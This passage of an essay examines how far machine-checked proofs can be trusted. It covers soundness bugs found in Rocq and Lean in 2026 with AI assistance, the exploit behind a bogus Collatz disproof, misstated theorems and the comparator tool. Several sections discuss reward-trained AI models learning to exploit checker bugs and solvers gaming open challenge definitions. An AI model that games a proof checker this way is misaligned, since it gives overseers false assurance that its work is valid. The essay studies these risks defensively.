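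Fonseca and colleagues built a set of testing tools on the same principle. The tools test only what the proofs assume, especially the shim layer, and detect 13 of the 16 bugs. seL4's developers likewise publish their assumptions, partly to show reviewers where to concentrate, and have people review the unproved assembly and start-up code by hand.

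## How often do proof checkers fail, and what changed when AI models began to look for the flaws?

When testers attacked CompCert, IronFleet and lean-zip, none of the bugs they found was in a proof assistant's kernel. But kernels have bugs too. Until 2026, people mostly discovered them while using or maintaining a proof assistant, but that year they began to search for them with AI models.

### Many bugs, but no false theorem

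In 2016 Adams wrote that "virtually all theorem provers" had been unsound in some earlier version, including HOL Light, Isabelle, Coq and Mizar, the four that mattered most in mathematics. Griffioen and Huisman complained in 1998 that PVS had let users prove true = false. In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu described a gap in Isabelle's test for circular definitions that let users prove a contradiction. Paulson says Isabelle has had few soundness bugs, though more than HOL Light or HOL4.

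The developers of Rocq, formerly called Coq, keep an unusually detailed public record of its critical bugs in Coq's *critical-bugs.md*. It covers stable releases since version 8.0, which appeared in 2004. The copy distributed with version 8.20, from 2024, lists 49 fixed bugs and six open ones, or between two and three a year. Monniaux and Boulmé quote a lower figure of one critical bug a year, but the developers define critical bugs broadly and include, for example, a command that sometimes fails to warn users about a dangerous setting.

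Of the 49 fixed bugs, 19 were in the machinery that Rocq's kernel uses to calculate. For 16 of those, the developers note that coqchk, Rocq's separate checker, was unaffected, usually because it doesn't use the fast machinery. A project's exposure to these bugs therefore depends on which features it uses. CompCert's proofs call Rocq's virtual machine directly in only a few places and never directly call the option that uses the OCaml compiler, though some tactics may do so indirectly.

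Some of these bugs lasted a long time. In May 2006 Rocq's developers added a feature that lets one definition serve at several levels of its hierarchy of types. They fixed a critical bug in this feature in October 2011, a more general form of the same bug in August 2019, and another variant that November. A library about sets relied on an axiom that contradicted the kernel's rules for recursion, so it was inconsistent from its introduction in version 6.1 until the developers removed the conflict in 2014.

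Yet nobody seems to have been misled about a theorem. In February 2016, someone on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics asked whether the community had ever certified a flawed result. Paulson replied that, as far as he knew, nobody had published a machine proof of a theorem that turned out to be false. Carneiro (2016), in *Talk on Formal Verification*, pointed out that this can't be literally true, because people usually demonstrate a soundness bug by publishing a proof of a contradiction. But he too knew of no major result with a subtle flaw caused by a bug. Opinion had hardly changed by the end of 2025, when *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large mathematical collaboration that used Lean, called soundness bugs "rare but not entirely non-existent".

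### Why honest users got away with it

An honest author would publish a false theorem because of a kernel bug only if they tried to prove something false and the proof relied on the bug at the point where the argument fails. People usually formalise theorems they already have good reason to believe, so a proof that relies on a bug is likely to be a bad proof of a true theorem, which somebody can repair later. Paulson also found it encouraging that users had generally recognised the errors themselves.

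Rocq's developers had such users in mind when they rated the risk of each bug. Gonthier found a bug in the part of the kernel that does calculations and worked out how to exploit it, but the developers called it "unrealistic to be exploited by chance". They rated another, in coqchk, as no risk because it requires a specially crafted file. They rated a multiplication fault on 32-bit machines as critical because it made every calculation with one library of large numbers wrong.

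These ratings make sense for people who want their proofs to be right, but they are little use against someone who wants a false proof accepted. That person will craft a file to exploit a flaw, and a checker that has never failed by accident may still be easy to fool deliberately.

The clean record is also less impressive than it sounds because few people had checked it. Adams complained that there had been little or no independent scrutiny of the three great formalisations of the time, those of the four-colour theorem, the Feit–Thompson theorem about finite groups and the Kepler conjecture. Anyone could rerun them, but he thought watching "hundreds of screenfuls of output whizz past" was hardly a thorough check. He wanted outside experts to audit formal proofs without assuming anything about the reputation of the people who wrote them.

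Routine rechecking has caught at least one flaw. In 2014 the Rocq developer Enrico Tassi ran coqchk on a large mathematical library and found that Rocq was failing to save some of the conditions that theorems depended on. The developers thought users could have exploited this flaw by mistake. This is close to the kind of case Paulson said in 2026 that he had never heard of, although coqchk is less independent of Rocq's kernel than nanoda is of Lean's.

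### Claude searches Rocq and Lean

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin reported an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 looked for proofs of falsehood in several checkers, with hints from experts:

| Checker | Proofs of falsehood found |
|---|---|
| Rocq | 7 |
| nanoda | 2 |
| lean4lean | 1 |
| Lean's official kernel | 0 |

If each of the seven Rocq proofs used a different bug, the experiment turned up as many critical bugs as Rocq's developers had recorded in two and a half years.

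The results don't show that Lean was safer than Rocq. Claude had better hints for Rocq, so finding nothing in Lean may only mean that it didn't know where to look. By the end of the summer, people using other AI models had found several bugs in Lean's official kernel.

The guard checker, part of Rocq's kernel, has been especially troublesome. A proof by induction in Rocq is a recursive function, which handles each number by calling itself on the one before. If Rocq allowed every recursive function, one could "prove" a false statement with a function that calls itself on the same input for ever. That function would have the right type but never produce a proof. The guard checker has to reject such functions and still recognise harmless recursion in its many forms.

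Two faults in the guard checker are now listed in security vulnerability databases. VulnCheck's *rocq prover before guard checker accepts fixpoint passed as a higher order* credits Stérin and Jonathan Brossard with one of them. OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026), published on 24 August, records the other. Both score 6.8 out of 10, which is medium severity, with a high impact on the integrity of results and none on secrecy. Rocq's developers used to ask how likely a user was to hit a bug by accident. Security ratings are based on the assumption that somebody will try to exploit the bug, which suits proofs from strangers and machines better.

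### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers released a fix for the kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. The fix made little difference to security, because any program that could exploit the bug already had more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof.

A more serious case followed three days later. The Collatz conjecture is that you will eventually reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly apply one rule, which is to halve the number when it is even and to triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody had found a starting number that fails, but AI models had become good at finding counterexamples to conjectures, as Paulson noted, so a disproof would not have been absurd.

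On 25 July, Ramana Kumar, who had helped to develop the verified prover Candle, published a Lean proof that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, the word that Lean authors put in place of a missing proof, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of the checker nanoda accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of `False` and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later and released a new version the same day.

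De Moura explains how the proof combined the two checkers' mistakes. Lean's kernel failed to check some of the arguments in nested inductive types. Nanoda checked those arguments, but the old copy failed to verify a name in another kind of expression. The proof placed an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in an argument that Lean's kernel did not check.

A week before Gopinathan's report, Jeremy Chen had reported the fault in nanoda and its developers had fixed it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, and Joachim Breitner suggested that both bugs were found in the same month because models able to find them had only just become available. But Kumar can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. If it had, publishing a bug so that people can fix it also helps anyone who wants to attack users who still run old versions. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026)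 accordingly urged people who check untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

People who write ordinary Lean could not have triggered the kernel bug, because the elaborator, which translates what they type, checks those arguments and rejects the faulty declaration. A program can reach the bug only by passing the declaration directly to the kernel. Mathematicians could therefore have used Lean for many more years without discovering the bug.

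### What a deliberate search found

Daniel Selsam's search of Lean's kernel after the Collatz affair led to six fixes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists three of them as fixing definite soundness issues and a fourth as fixing a possible one. One of the three definite issues could have let a false proof past comparator unless someone also ran a checker such as nanoda. Comparator's public website now runs nanoda by default.

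Selsam then reported three more ways to prove `False`, which he had found with OpenAI's internal models. Lean's developers fixed them on 21 August, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026). All three required a deliberately constructed input. Altogether, Lean's developers released fixes for at least eight soundness faults in a month:

| Fix released | Where the fault lay | Who found it | Effect on nanoda |
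|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | definitions whose contents Lean hides | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | not reported |
| 28 July | nested inductive types | Kumar, with AI assistance | none |
| 10 August | module system | Selsam, with an OpenAI system | none |
| 10 August | levels in the hierarchy of types | Selsam, with an OpenAI system | none |
| 10 August | names the kernel uses internally | Selsam, with an OpenAI system | none |
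| 21 August | stored results of equality tests | Selsam, with OpenAI models | none |
| 21 August | test for whether something is a proposition | Selsam, with OpenAI models | accepted the false proof |
| 21 August | memory management in Lean's runtime | Selsam, with OpenAI models | none |

The seventh row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on a second checker. In the Collatz case, two checkers had unrelated bugs, but here the same false proof got past both with no separate trick for nanoda. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean did not have this fault, although it did have the fault in nested inductive types. So lean4lean was the better second checker in this case, and nanoda was better in the other. Repairing the fault took two attempts because a copy of the faulty test remained in another file.

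The August release also dealt with a problem underneath the kernel, in GMP, the separate library that Lean uses for arithmetic on very large numbers. Lean's portable Linux versions had used an old release of GMP, and bugs in old releases can make Lean accept false results in rare cases. Lean now requires a newer release, and by default the kernel does not calculate with numbers that take up more than 128 megabytes. The kernel also now checks the rules it generates for inductive types, which it used to install without checking. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) calls these extra checks hardening, meaning they guard against mistakes nobody has found yet.

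### A contradiction outside the kernel

In September the security company Trail of Bits published its short bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its researchers had come across the underlying fault while testing a new way of reviewing code with GPT-5.6.

Many functions in Lean have two versions, a logical definition that the kernel uses and compiled code that runs faster. For one function that extracts pieces of text, the two versions gave different answers on an extreme input. A proof could establish one answer by ordinary reasoning and the other by native evaluation, which relies on the compiled code. Because the two answers contradict each other, they can be used to prove any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

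Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory fault about three hours after the report and removed the disagreement between the two versions five days after the report. The kernel had worked as designed. Native evaluation adds an axiom to the proof, and Lean lists that axiom when a user checks what the proof assumes. The Fermat proof that Anthropic published has no such axiom, so it can't have used this trick.

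Checking the list of axioms is therefore worthwhile, but the command that prints it may have bugs. Jason Rute gave this warning in a May 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, saying that a tool for checking proofs from an untrusted agent should not rely on the command because it is part of the user interface. His caution was reasonable, since Coq's bug list includes three cases where Rocq's equivalent command fails to mention a dangerous setting, though coqchk rejects the affected files in all three.

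### Proofs written to be accepted

If a statement is false, a mathematician who wants to know whether it is true will fail to prove it, become suspicious and perhaps look for a counterexample. An AI model that gets a reward for each accepted proof may make thousands of attempts, and only those that exploit a fault in the proof checker can earn the reward. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, so the model can come to rely on a trick it first found by luck, even without any intent to deceive.

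People have also worked to get proofs accepted. To finish the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, Hales divided the main text into around 700 lemmas and offered a cash bounty for each. According to Adams, a submission could contain anything as long as it added no axioms and proved the agreed statement under the agreed name. Around ten people had their work accepted. There is no sign that any of them cheated, and they had little reason to, since they cared about the theorem they were helping to establish.

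No incident in 2026 clearly shows a model exploiting a bug when asked for an honest proof. Hulin and Stérin were looking for bugs, and Trail of Bits was reviewing code. Lean's developers attribute the three bugs from August to "AI adversarial testing", which means a deliberate search, though some people have wondered whether a few of the bugs that OpenAI's models found came from cheating during training.

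Two specialists in formal methods have made a public bet of $256, with the winnings going to charity. One of them predicts that within a year somebody will post an AI-written Lean proof that passes comparator but is wrong, and that the flaw will take at least 48 hours to find even with two or more experienced Lean programmers discussing the proof. He argues that companies will train models heavily on Lean because it clearly accepts or rejects each proof, and that models trained this way keep learning to cheat. He admits that anyone who reviewed Kumar's Collatz proof could tell it was a cheat, but he expects a later one to be better hidden.

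The other, who writes and reviews Lean tactics and similar programs, also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating. He is betting that experts will expose the cheats within two days of examining them. He argues that exploits tend to be brittle and that Lean lets people examine a proof in many ways. For example, the elaborator rejects the faulty declaration from the Collatz proof if you write it out as ordinary Lean and enter it again. A program could do this automatically for every declaration in a suspicious proof.

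His argument is persuasive for a proof that experts already suspect. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture gets that kind of attention because it would be sensational. Hardly anyone will spend two days examining a proof that a payroll program update is correct, and the bet does not cover such cases. The bet also won't settle whether models exploit kernel bugs unprompted, because the predicted proof would count even if somebody had told the model to cheat, or if the only fault was a theorem statement that did not mean what it seemed to.

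### How much does a second checker help?

Suppose that each of two checkers wrongly accepts one in every 1,000 bogus proofs, chosen at random. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both accept a particular bogus proof is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

A third such checker would bring it down to one in a billion. This is why people find agreement between checkers so reassuring.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. In general, the second factor should be the chance that the second checker fails on those proofs that have already fooled the first. The eight faults in Lean give a very rough idea of its size. The effect on nanoda is known for seven of them, and nanoda shared one. If one in seven were typical, the chance that both accept a bogus proof would be

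1/1,000 × 1/7 = 1/7,000,

which is over 140 times the first figure. Seven faults are far too few for a reliable estimate, and they come from people who were searching Lean's kernel, not from a random sample. But the example shows how quickly a shared mistake uses up the benefit of a second checker.

Both calculations concern a single proof that nobody has selected. Someone who searches can keep trying until a proof passes. Even with a chance of one in a million per attempt, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

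1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^n.

That comes to 63% after a million attempts and about 95% after three million. A searcher who learns from failures will need fewer.

Kumar's proof showed that a skilled searcher need not rely on luck. The risk from such a searcher depends on whether each checker has any usable bug. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a given checker has one at the moment. If bugs occur independently and a single proof can combine them, there is a 25% chance that some invalid proof can pass two checkers, and a 12.5% chance for three. The second checker therefore halves the risk rather than dividing it by 1,000, which is still worth a few minutes of computing.

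If a searcher takes a week to find a bug in one checker, finding one in each of two checkers takes about two weeks, plus the time to combine them. Adding the second checker therefore roughly doubles the work, rather than multiplying it by a thousand. Old versions make the search easier, because the searcher can look up bugs that the developers have already fixed. The Collatz proof needed only a version of the checker nanoda that was one week out of date.

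The searcher has one lasting disadvantage, which is that checkers keep improving after a proof is published. Anyone who has kept the proof can run it through later versions, so a false theorem stays accepted only if its proof passes those too. The current version of nanoda, for example, rejects Kumar's proof.

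## Who checks that the theorem says what it should?

In January 2012 Matthias Schmalz asked the Isabelle mailing list whether any prover gave stronger guarantees of soundness than Isabelle. Lawrence Paulson replied that he had "never seen a piece of work spoilt by soundness bugs", but had seen many spoilt by "unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties". Randy Pollack of Edinburgh agreed that users have to read and understand any theorem they want to believe, along with every definition it depends on. He added that, at least in principle, they don't have to worry about the proof, because another program can recheck it.

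A kernel can't do this reading for them, because its input doesn't include what the author meant. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose somebody asks an AI model to formalise "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and the model writes "prime" instead of "odd". There are also infinitely many primes, so the new statement has a correct proof, and Lean or any bug-free kernel would accept it.

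### A false misstatement and a true one

Buzzard's November 2026 post on Xena contains a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles without complaint. With the letters changed, it looks like this:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

In words, for all natural numbers x, y, z and n, if n is greater than 2, then x^n + y^n does not equal z^n. But Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and the statement fails when x, y and z are all 0. It still compiles, because compiling a definition shows only that it is well-formed.

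Like the false lemmas in Anthropic's Fermat project, this mistake mostly wastes time. But if the author asks a model to prove or disprove the statement, the model can return a valid one-line disproof. Nobody would be fooled in Fermat's case, but with a more obscure conjecture somebody might announce a counterexample.

A misstatement that happens to be true is harder to notice. *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026) describes one from a Lean project on prime numbers. GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, had translated an inequality into Lean, and Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof quickly proved the translation. The inequality should have contained n^(3/2), which is n times its square root. But the translation divided 3 by 2 as natural numbers, and Lean rounds such divisions down, so 3/2 became 1 and n^(3/2) became n. When n is 100, this gives 100 instead of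 1,000.

Tao thought the fault was probably his own, because he had not carefully enough reviewed a translation that "looked" right. He approved a correction, which meant throwing away AlphaProof's proof, and opened a new task for the inequality he had wanted. He wrote that a person formalising the lemma might have noticed that it was oddly stated or suspiciously easy, but that an AI tool may simply prove it.

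He also thought the project would eventually have caught the mistake, when somebody tried to use the inequality in a larger proof and found that it didn't fit. That safeguard works for lemmas but not for a project's final theorem, because no later step uses it.

### What the Lean code for 722 papers proves

Buzzard wrote his post for people who are told that a result must be correct because "the proof is checked in Lean". He advises them to check first whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, and then whether the code compiles. When he wrote, nobody had systematically run these checks on the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October, though he had no reason to think the papers would fail them.

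It isn't even obvious how many of those papers have Lean code. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the announcement of 6 October, mentions formalisations of "many of the proofs" and promises more. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 42% come with a complete Lean certificate, while Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), an article on a French news site, gives only 22%. Buzzard gives two more figures:

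| Source | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Actu Alt Plus, 8 October | papers whose main result Lean has checked | 162 of 722, or 22% |
| Leech and colleagues, 10 October | results with a complete Lean certificate | 42%, apparently of 372, or about 156 |
| Xena, 12 November | papers with some Lean code | about 45% of 722, or about 325 |
| Xena, 12 November | theorems with Lean code | 290 |

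The first two figures probably describe the same thing. A catalogue of part of the release, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), marks Lean code by group rather than by paper, and 162 would be 44% of the 372 groups. So Actu Alt Plus most likely divided a number of groups by a number of papers. Buzzard's figures are higher partly because one group can contain several papers and he counts any Lean code. OpenAI had also had another month to add code. His two figures may differ because several papers can share a formalised theorem, but he doesn't explain the difference.

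None of these figures is the number of main theorems that Lean has checked. Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems, the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, with no restrictions. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls this corollary an impressive achievement but not the advertised one. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on the social network Mathstodon, believes that the paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same problem.

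OpenAI had said only that the code went with the papers, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some of the formalisations were finished. Still, anyone who sees a paper next to accepted Lean code will naturally assume that the code proves the result in the paper's title. Subtracting the 38 leaves about 250 theorems for which the code at least includes an attempt to state the main result.

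Some such statements are much harder to check than others. One of the OpenAI papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues point out that the Lean statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for rigging. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that rests on more than 10,000 lines of new code. That code contains no proof and was needed just to state the conjecture, because Mathlib lacks some of the definitions.

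### The 5,600 lines under the classification

Axiom's classification theorem lies between these extremes. Groups are algebraic structures that describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are of whole numbers. The theorem is that every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. To state it in Lean, somebody has to define every family and exception, and Mathlib has few of the sporadic groups.

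Axiom's definitions are in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. The file with the theorem's statement imports over 250,000 lines from more than 900 files, and about 5,600 of those lines are definitions that determine what the statement means. Buzzard hasn't met anybody who claims to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups. He writes that Axiom's proof of the statement is by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

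This isn't circular, because a successful proof rules out any mistake that leaves a group off the list. Suppose the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, accidentally described some other group. The real Monster would then be missing from the list but would still be a finite simple group, so the theorem would be false, and a sound kernel would accept no proof of it.

It doesn't rule out mistakes in the other direction. If one entry were loose enough to cover every finite simple group, the theorem would be true but worthless. Dozens of agents would hardly have needed 43.1 million lines to prove that, so such a large mistake is very unlikely. A definition that was slightly too broad, or a definition of "simple" that was slightly too narrow, could more easily go unnoticed. Somebody who knows the sporadic groups should read the 5,600 lines, which is tedious but far less work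 than reading the proof.

### The theorem is proved, but is the paper right?

Even if the formal statement is perfect, a Lean proof of it may not show that the paper's written proof is correct. Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks called autoformalisation. In the easier one, somebody has already translated the theorem correctly, and a model uses the written proof as a guide to find any proof that Lean accepts. In the harder one, the model must faithfully translate the whole text, including the definitions, lemmas and reasoning.

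They show the difference with a school exercise: prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, but the original expression is 1. When they asked for this argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean therefore checked a proof of the theorem, but not the argument they had submitted, which is still wrong.

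A model that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it will tend to replace a faulty written proof with a different one, because it can't succeed otherwise.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which Hales lists among the theorems people have formalised. One is in a lemma that undoes a derivative taken in a fixed direction and bounds how rough the answer can be. To control m derivatives of the answer, the written lemma needs m + 4 derivatives of the original function, while the closest Lean theorems need m + 5. Both proofs break the function into waves and sum an infinite series with one term per wave. The terms shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency in the written proof and like the inverse fourth power in the Lean proof. Both series converge, but the inverse fourth power requires an extra derivative, so the Lean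 estimate is weaker.

The other difference is in a step towards showing that two solutions must be the same. The written proof bounds a term involving pressure using only the size of the difference between the solutions. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, because the Lean proof uses a different argument that relies on more elementary facts. Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare.

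None of this casts doubt on the formal theorem. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code "merely tells us that the theorem is correct", and they don't claim that OpenAI's written proof contains an error. The Lean proof uses its own estimates, which are evidently good enough, since the kernel accepted the result. But the code doesn't confirm the written argument. A mathematician can safely cite the theorem, but one who wants to use the sharper estimate from the paper needs somebody to check that page in the ordinary way.

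OpenAI's repository describes its contents as formalisations of "the results presented in" the paper. That is accurate if "results" means the main theorems, but I expect many readers to be misled into thinking it includes every lemma.

### Could a program guarantee a faithful translation?

Bastounis and colleagues argue that the harder job is "harder than any computational problem". Their example is an imaginary textbook with a numbered list of equations in whole numbers, each containing n and some other unknowns. For one of these equations, the author lets N be the smallest n for which it has no solution, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and remarks that obviously (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

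The remark is trivial if r exists. But r exists only if N does, and N exists only if some value of n leaves the equation without a solution. When there are enough unknowns, no program can correctly decide whether such a value exists for every equation, even if it could solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. Bastounis and colleagues then strengthen the result by showing that, however far one goes up the standard ranking of unsolvable problems, some mathematical texts contain ambiguities at least that hard to resolve.

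In some cases, such as the equation x + y = n, a person can see the trouble at once. Whatever n is, x = n and y = 0 is a solution, so N doesn't exist and r is meaningless. Yet Lean will accept a translation of the remark. Its library has a function that returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. With that function, N is 0, r is 1, and the identity reduces to 4 = 4.

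A translator who doesn't know about the default value can easily turn nonsense into a theorem. The impossibility result concerns a program that must give the right verdict on every possible text, so it is less alarming than it sounds. Similarly, no program can decide for every recursive function whether it stops, but Rocq's guard checker avoids the problem by rejecting any function it doesn't recognise as safe. A cautious translator could refuse doubtful passages in the same way, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that a faithful one would have to. It could also write "if N exists, then" in front of the remark and leave somebody else to prove that N exists. People translate mathematics into Lean every day, even though they have no known way round the limit either.

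Meta's experience is better evidence that faithful translation is hard in practice. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users' reactions. Meta had reported that 56% of the target statements in one book were formalised, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent examined the algebraic geometry and concluded that the system had proved what was already in Mathlib and failed at everything else. These readers sampled only some of the books, but Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, mainly with other AI models, and people soon rejected statements that had passed those checks.

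### Reading only the definitions

Pollack's advice from 2012 is still the basic remedy. Anyone who trusts the kernel can skip the proofs and read only the statement and the definitions it depends on. *Why Lean?*, a set of notes on verified software, reports an estimate from the Lean Atlas paper that this removes the need to review 95% to 99% of a project, if one also trusts Mathlib. *Why Lean?* describes this as making review 20 to 100 times more efficient. The classification fits the estimate, since 5,600 lines is about 2% of the 250,000 its statement imports.

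A slip matters most in the few lines that remain, and readers do miss mistakes. Tao knows that 3/2 isn't 1, but he still let the translation through. Google DeepMind warns visitors to *Formal Papers*, its collection of AI-formalised research, that people still need to verify the statements even though Lean's kernel has checked all the proofs. Referees may not be able to do this. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion started by Rute (2025), Timothy Chow thought it very hard for an average referee to make sure that a Lean theorem is the same as the one in a preprint, even when the author is cooperative.

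The way a prover displays a theorem can also mislead a careful reader. Schmalz observed that a user can configure Isabelle to read "False" as "True", so that it appears to prove a falsehood. Mark Adams added that most provers in the HOL family could display theorems ambiguously, for example by leaving out types, so that two different statements might look identical. An honest author has no reason to exploit this, but a reader checking machine-written code would do well to view the statement with all special notation switched off.

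### What comparator compares

Comparator, the tool that Anthropic used on its Fermat proof, stops an author from quietly changing the statement. According to *Comparator*, its documentation, it works as follows:

1. The person who wants a proof writes a challenge file, which contains the statement with `sorry` in place of the proof.
2. Whoever claims to have a proof supplies a solution file with the same statement and a real proof.
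3. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox and confirms that the statement, and every definition it uses, is the same in each.
4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, then has Lean's kernel check everything again. The user can ask for nanoda as well.

This catches a solver who redefines "prime" halfway down a file. It doesn't guarantee that the challenge file is right, so the user has to be able to trust that file and everything it imports. If somebody had put Tao's mistranslated inequality in a challenge file, comparator would have correctly passed AlphaProof's proof. The Lean statement for the paper on Lech's conjecture is in a folder of comparator challenges. A pass there confirms only Corollary 5.4, not the conjecture in the paper's title.

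Comparator is also weaker when the solver has to fill in a definition. Suppose a challenge requires the solver to supply a statement called Answer and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when Answer is. The user hopes the solver will put "true" or "false" for Answer. But the solver can put the Riemann hypothesis itself, and then the proof takes one step, since every statement is equivalent to itself. The documentation therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person, whenever a challenge leaves a definition open.

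Jason Rute wanted the Lean community to agree on challenge files for well-known open problems. Many people would then examine the same few lines, instead of each reader judging a new translation, though Rute warned that these files could be misstated too. Elliot Glazer thought Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis had already had this kind of scrutiny. It's a good plan for famous conjectures, but it does little for a lemma that first appears in a preprint.

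### Testing a definition

One can test a definition the way programmers test a function, by trying it on inputs for which the answer is known. Evaluating n^(3/2) at n = 4 in Lean would have returned 4 instead of 8, which would have made the mistake obvious. For a new definition of a group, one can prove small theorems that ought to hold. For example, the smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, so a definition of it that gives any other number is wrong.

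Joseph Myers argued in Rute's discussion that a definition may need a collection of such lemmas before it goes into Mathlib, to justify that it is correct and usable. He said that having enough lemmas to be confident the definition means what people intended is different from having enough to prove serious results with it. Developing enough for serious results takes more work but tests the definition better, since people discover most faults in a definition by trying to use it. Tao's confidence that his project would have corrected itself rests on the same idea.

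Tests miss cases their author didn't think of. Someone who tried Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem on a thousand sets of positive numbers would have found nothing wrong with it. Passing a test may also show less than it seems to. Two different simple groups have 20,160 elements, so a definition meant for one could describe the other and still give the right size.

### Writing the statement twice

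Two people, or two different models, can also translate the same English statement independently. If one version of Fermat's Last Theorem excludes zero and the other doesn't, comparing them will expose the difference. Lean can check a proof that the two versions are equivalent, so nobody has to judge by eye whether two different-looking definitions agree.

A proof that two formal statements of a theorem are equivalent is informative only if it doesn't use the theorem itself. Any two true statements are logically equivalent, so once somebody has proved both, Lean will accept their equivalence immediately. In this sense, "there are infinitely many odd numbers" is equivalent to "there are infinitely many primes". It is safer to compare the definitions, for example by proving that two constructions of the Monster give the same group, or to compare the statements before anybody has proved either.

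Two translators can also make the same mistake, such as forgetting that Lean's natural numbers include zero. This is especially likely if both are models trained on much the same Lean code. Having a model translate the Lean back into English and comparing that with the original doesn't help either because, as Bastounis and colleagues point out, somebody then has to check that the second translation is faithful too.

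## How much confidence does a verified artefact deserve when a learned system built part of it?

How much confidence a verified artefact deserves depends mainly on which part the learned system built. If the system wrote only the proof, the kernel checks that proof, and the user loses very little assurance. If it also wrote the specification, the guarantee may be worthless, because the kernel cannot check whether the specification matches what the user wanted.

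| Part a learned system wrote | What still protects the user | What a person has to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | the kernel, which rejects invalid steps | the statement and the list of axioms |
| Code | the proof, if it concerns exactly this code | which properties and which parts of the product the proof covers |
| Specification | very little, though a failed proof or a test exposes some mistakes | every line of the statement and its definitions |
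| Model of the machine | measurements on the real machine | the assumptions, and how anyone tested them |
| Checking tool | a second checker, or a proof that the tool is correct | what that proof assumes, and which program checked it |

### Adding up the risks

Suppose a company sells a verified program and tells customers that it never loses their data. If the formal statement expresses that claim, the proof is valid, and the machine behaves as the proof assumes, then no data will go missing. A loss therefore means that at least one of these three conditions failed. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, so

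P(loss) ≤ P(the statement is wrong) + P(the checker accepted a bad proof) + P(an assumption about the machine fails).

The "machine" here includes the compiler and the operating system as well as the hardware. The sum is an upper limit whether or not the three failures are independent. It can overstate the risk, because a program may work even if somebody misstated the theorem about it.

The numbers in this table are invented, but they show how the sum behaves:

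| Situation | Statement | Checker | Machine | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick review, one checker | 2% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 2.51% |
| Quick review, two checkers | 2% | 0.001% | 0.5% | 2.501% |
| Careful review, one checker | 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 1.51% |
| A model weakens some specifications | 11.8% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 12.31% |

With these figures, adding a second checker hardly changes the total, while spending an afternoon on the statement cuts it by two-fifths. A second checker would help more if the statement were short and famous, or if somebody had a motive to cheat.

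The sum has no term for the author of the proof, because whether the kernel accepts the proof doesn't depend on who wrote it. But the author can increase the other terms.

One way is by producing too much to review. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Somebody still needs to read the statements that those 180 million lines prove, though not the lines themselves. At the rates in the table's first row, a thousand verified programs would include up to 25 failures on average. A reviewer who spent an hour on each statement would need about half a working year, and one who hurried would let through more mistakes than the 2% the table allows for.

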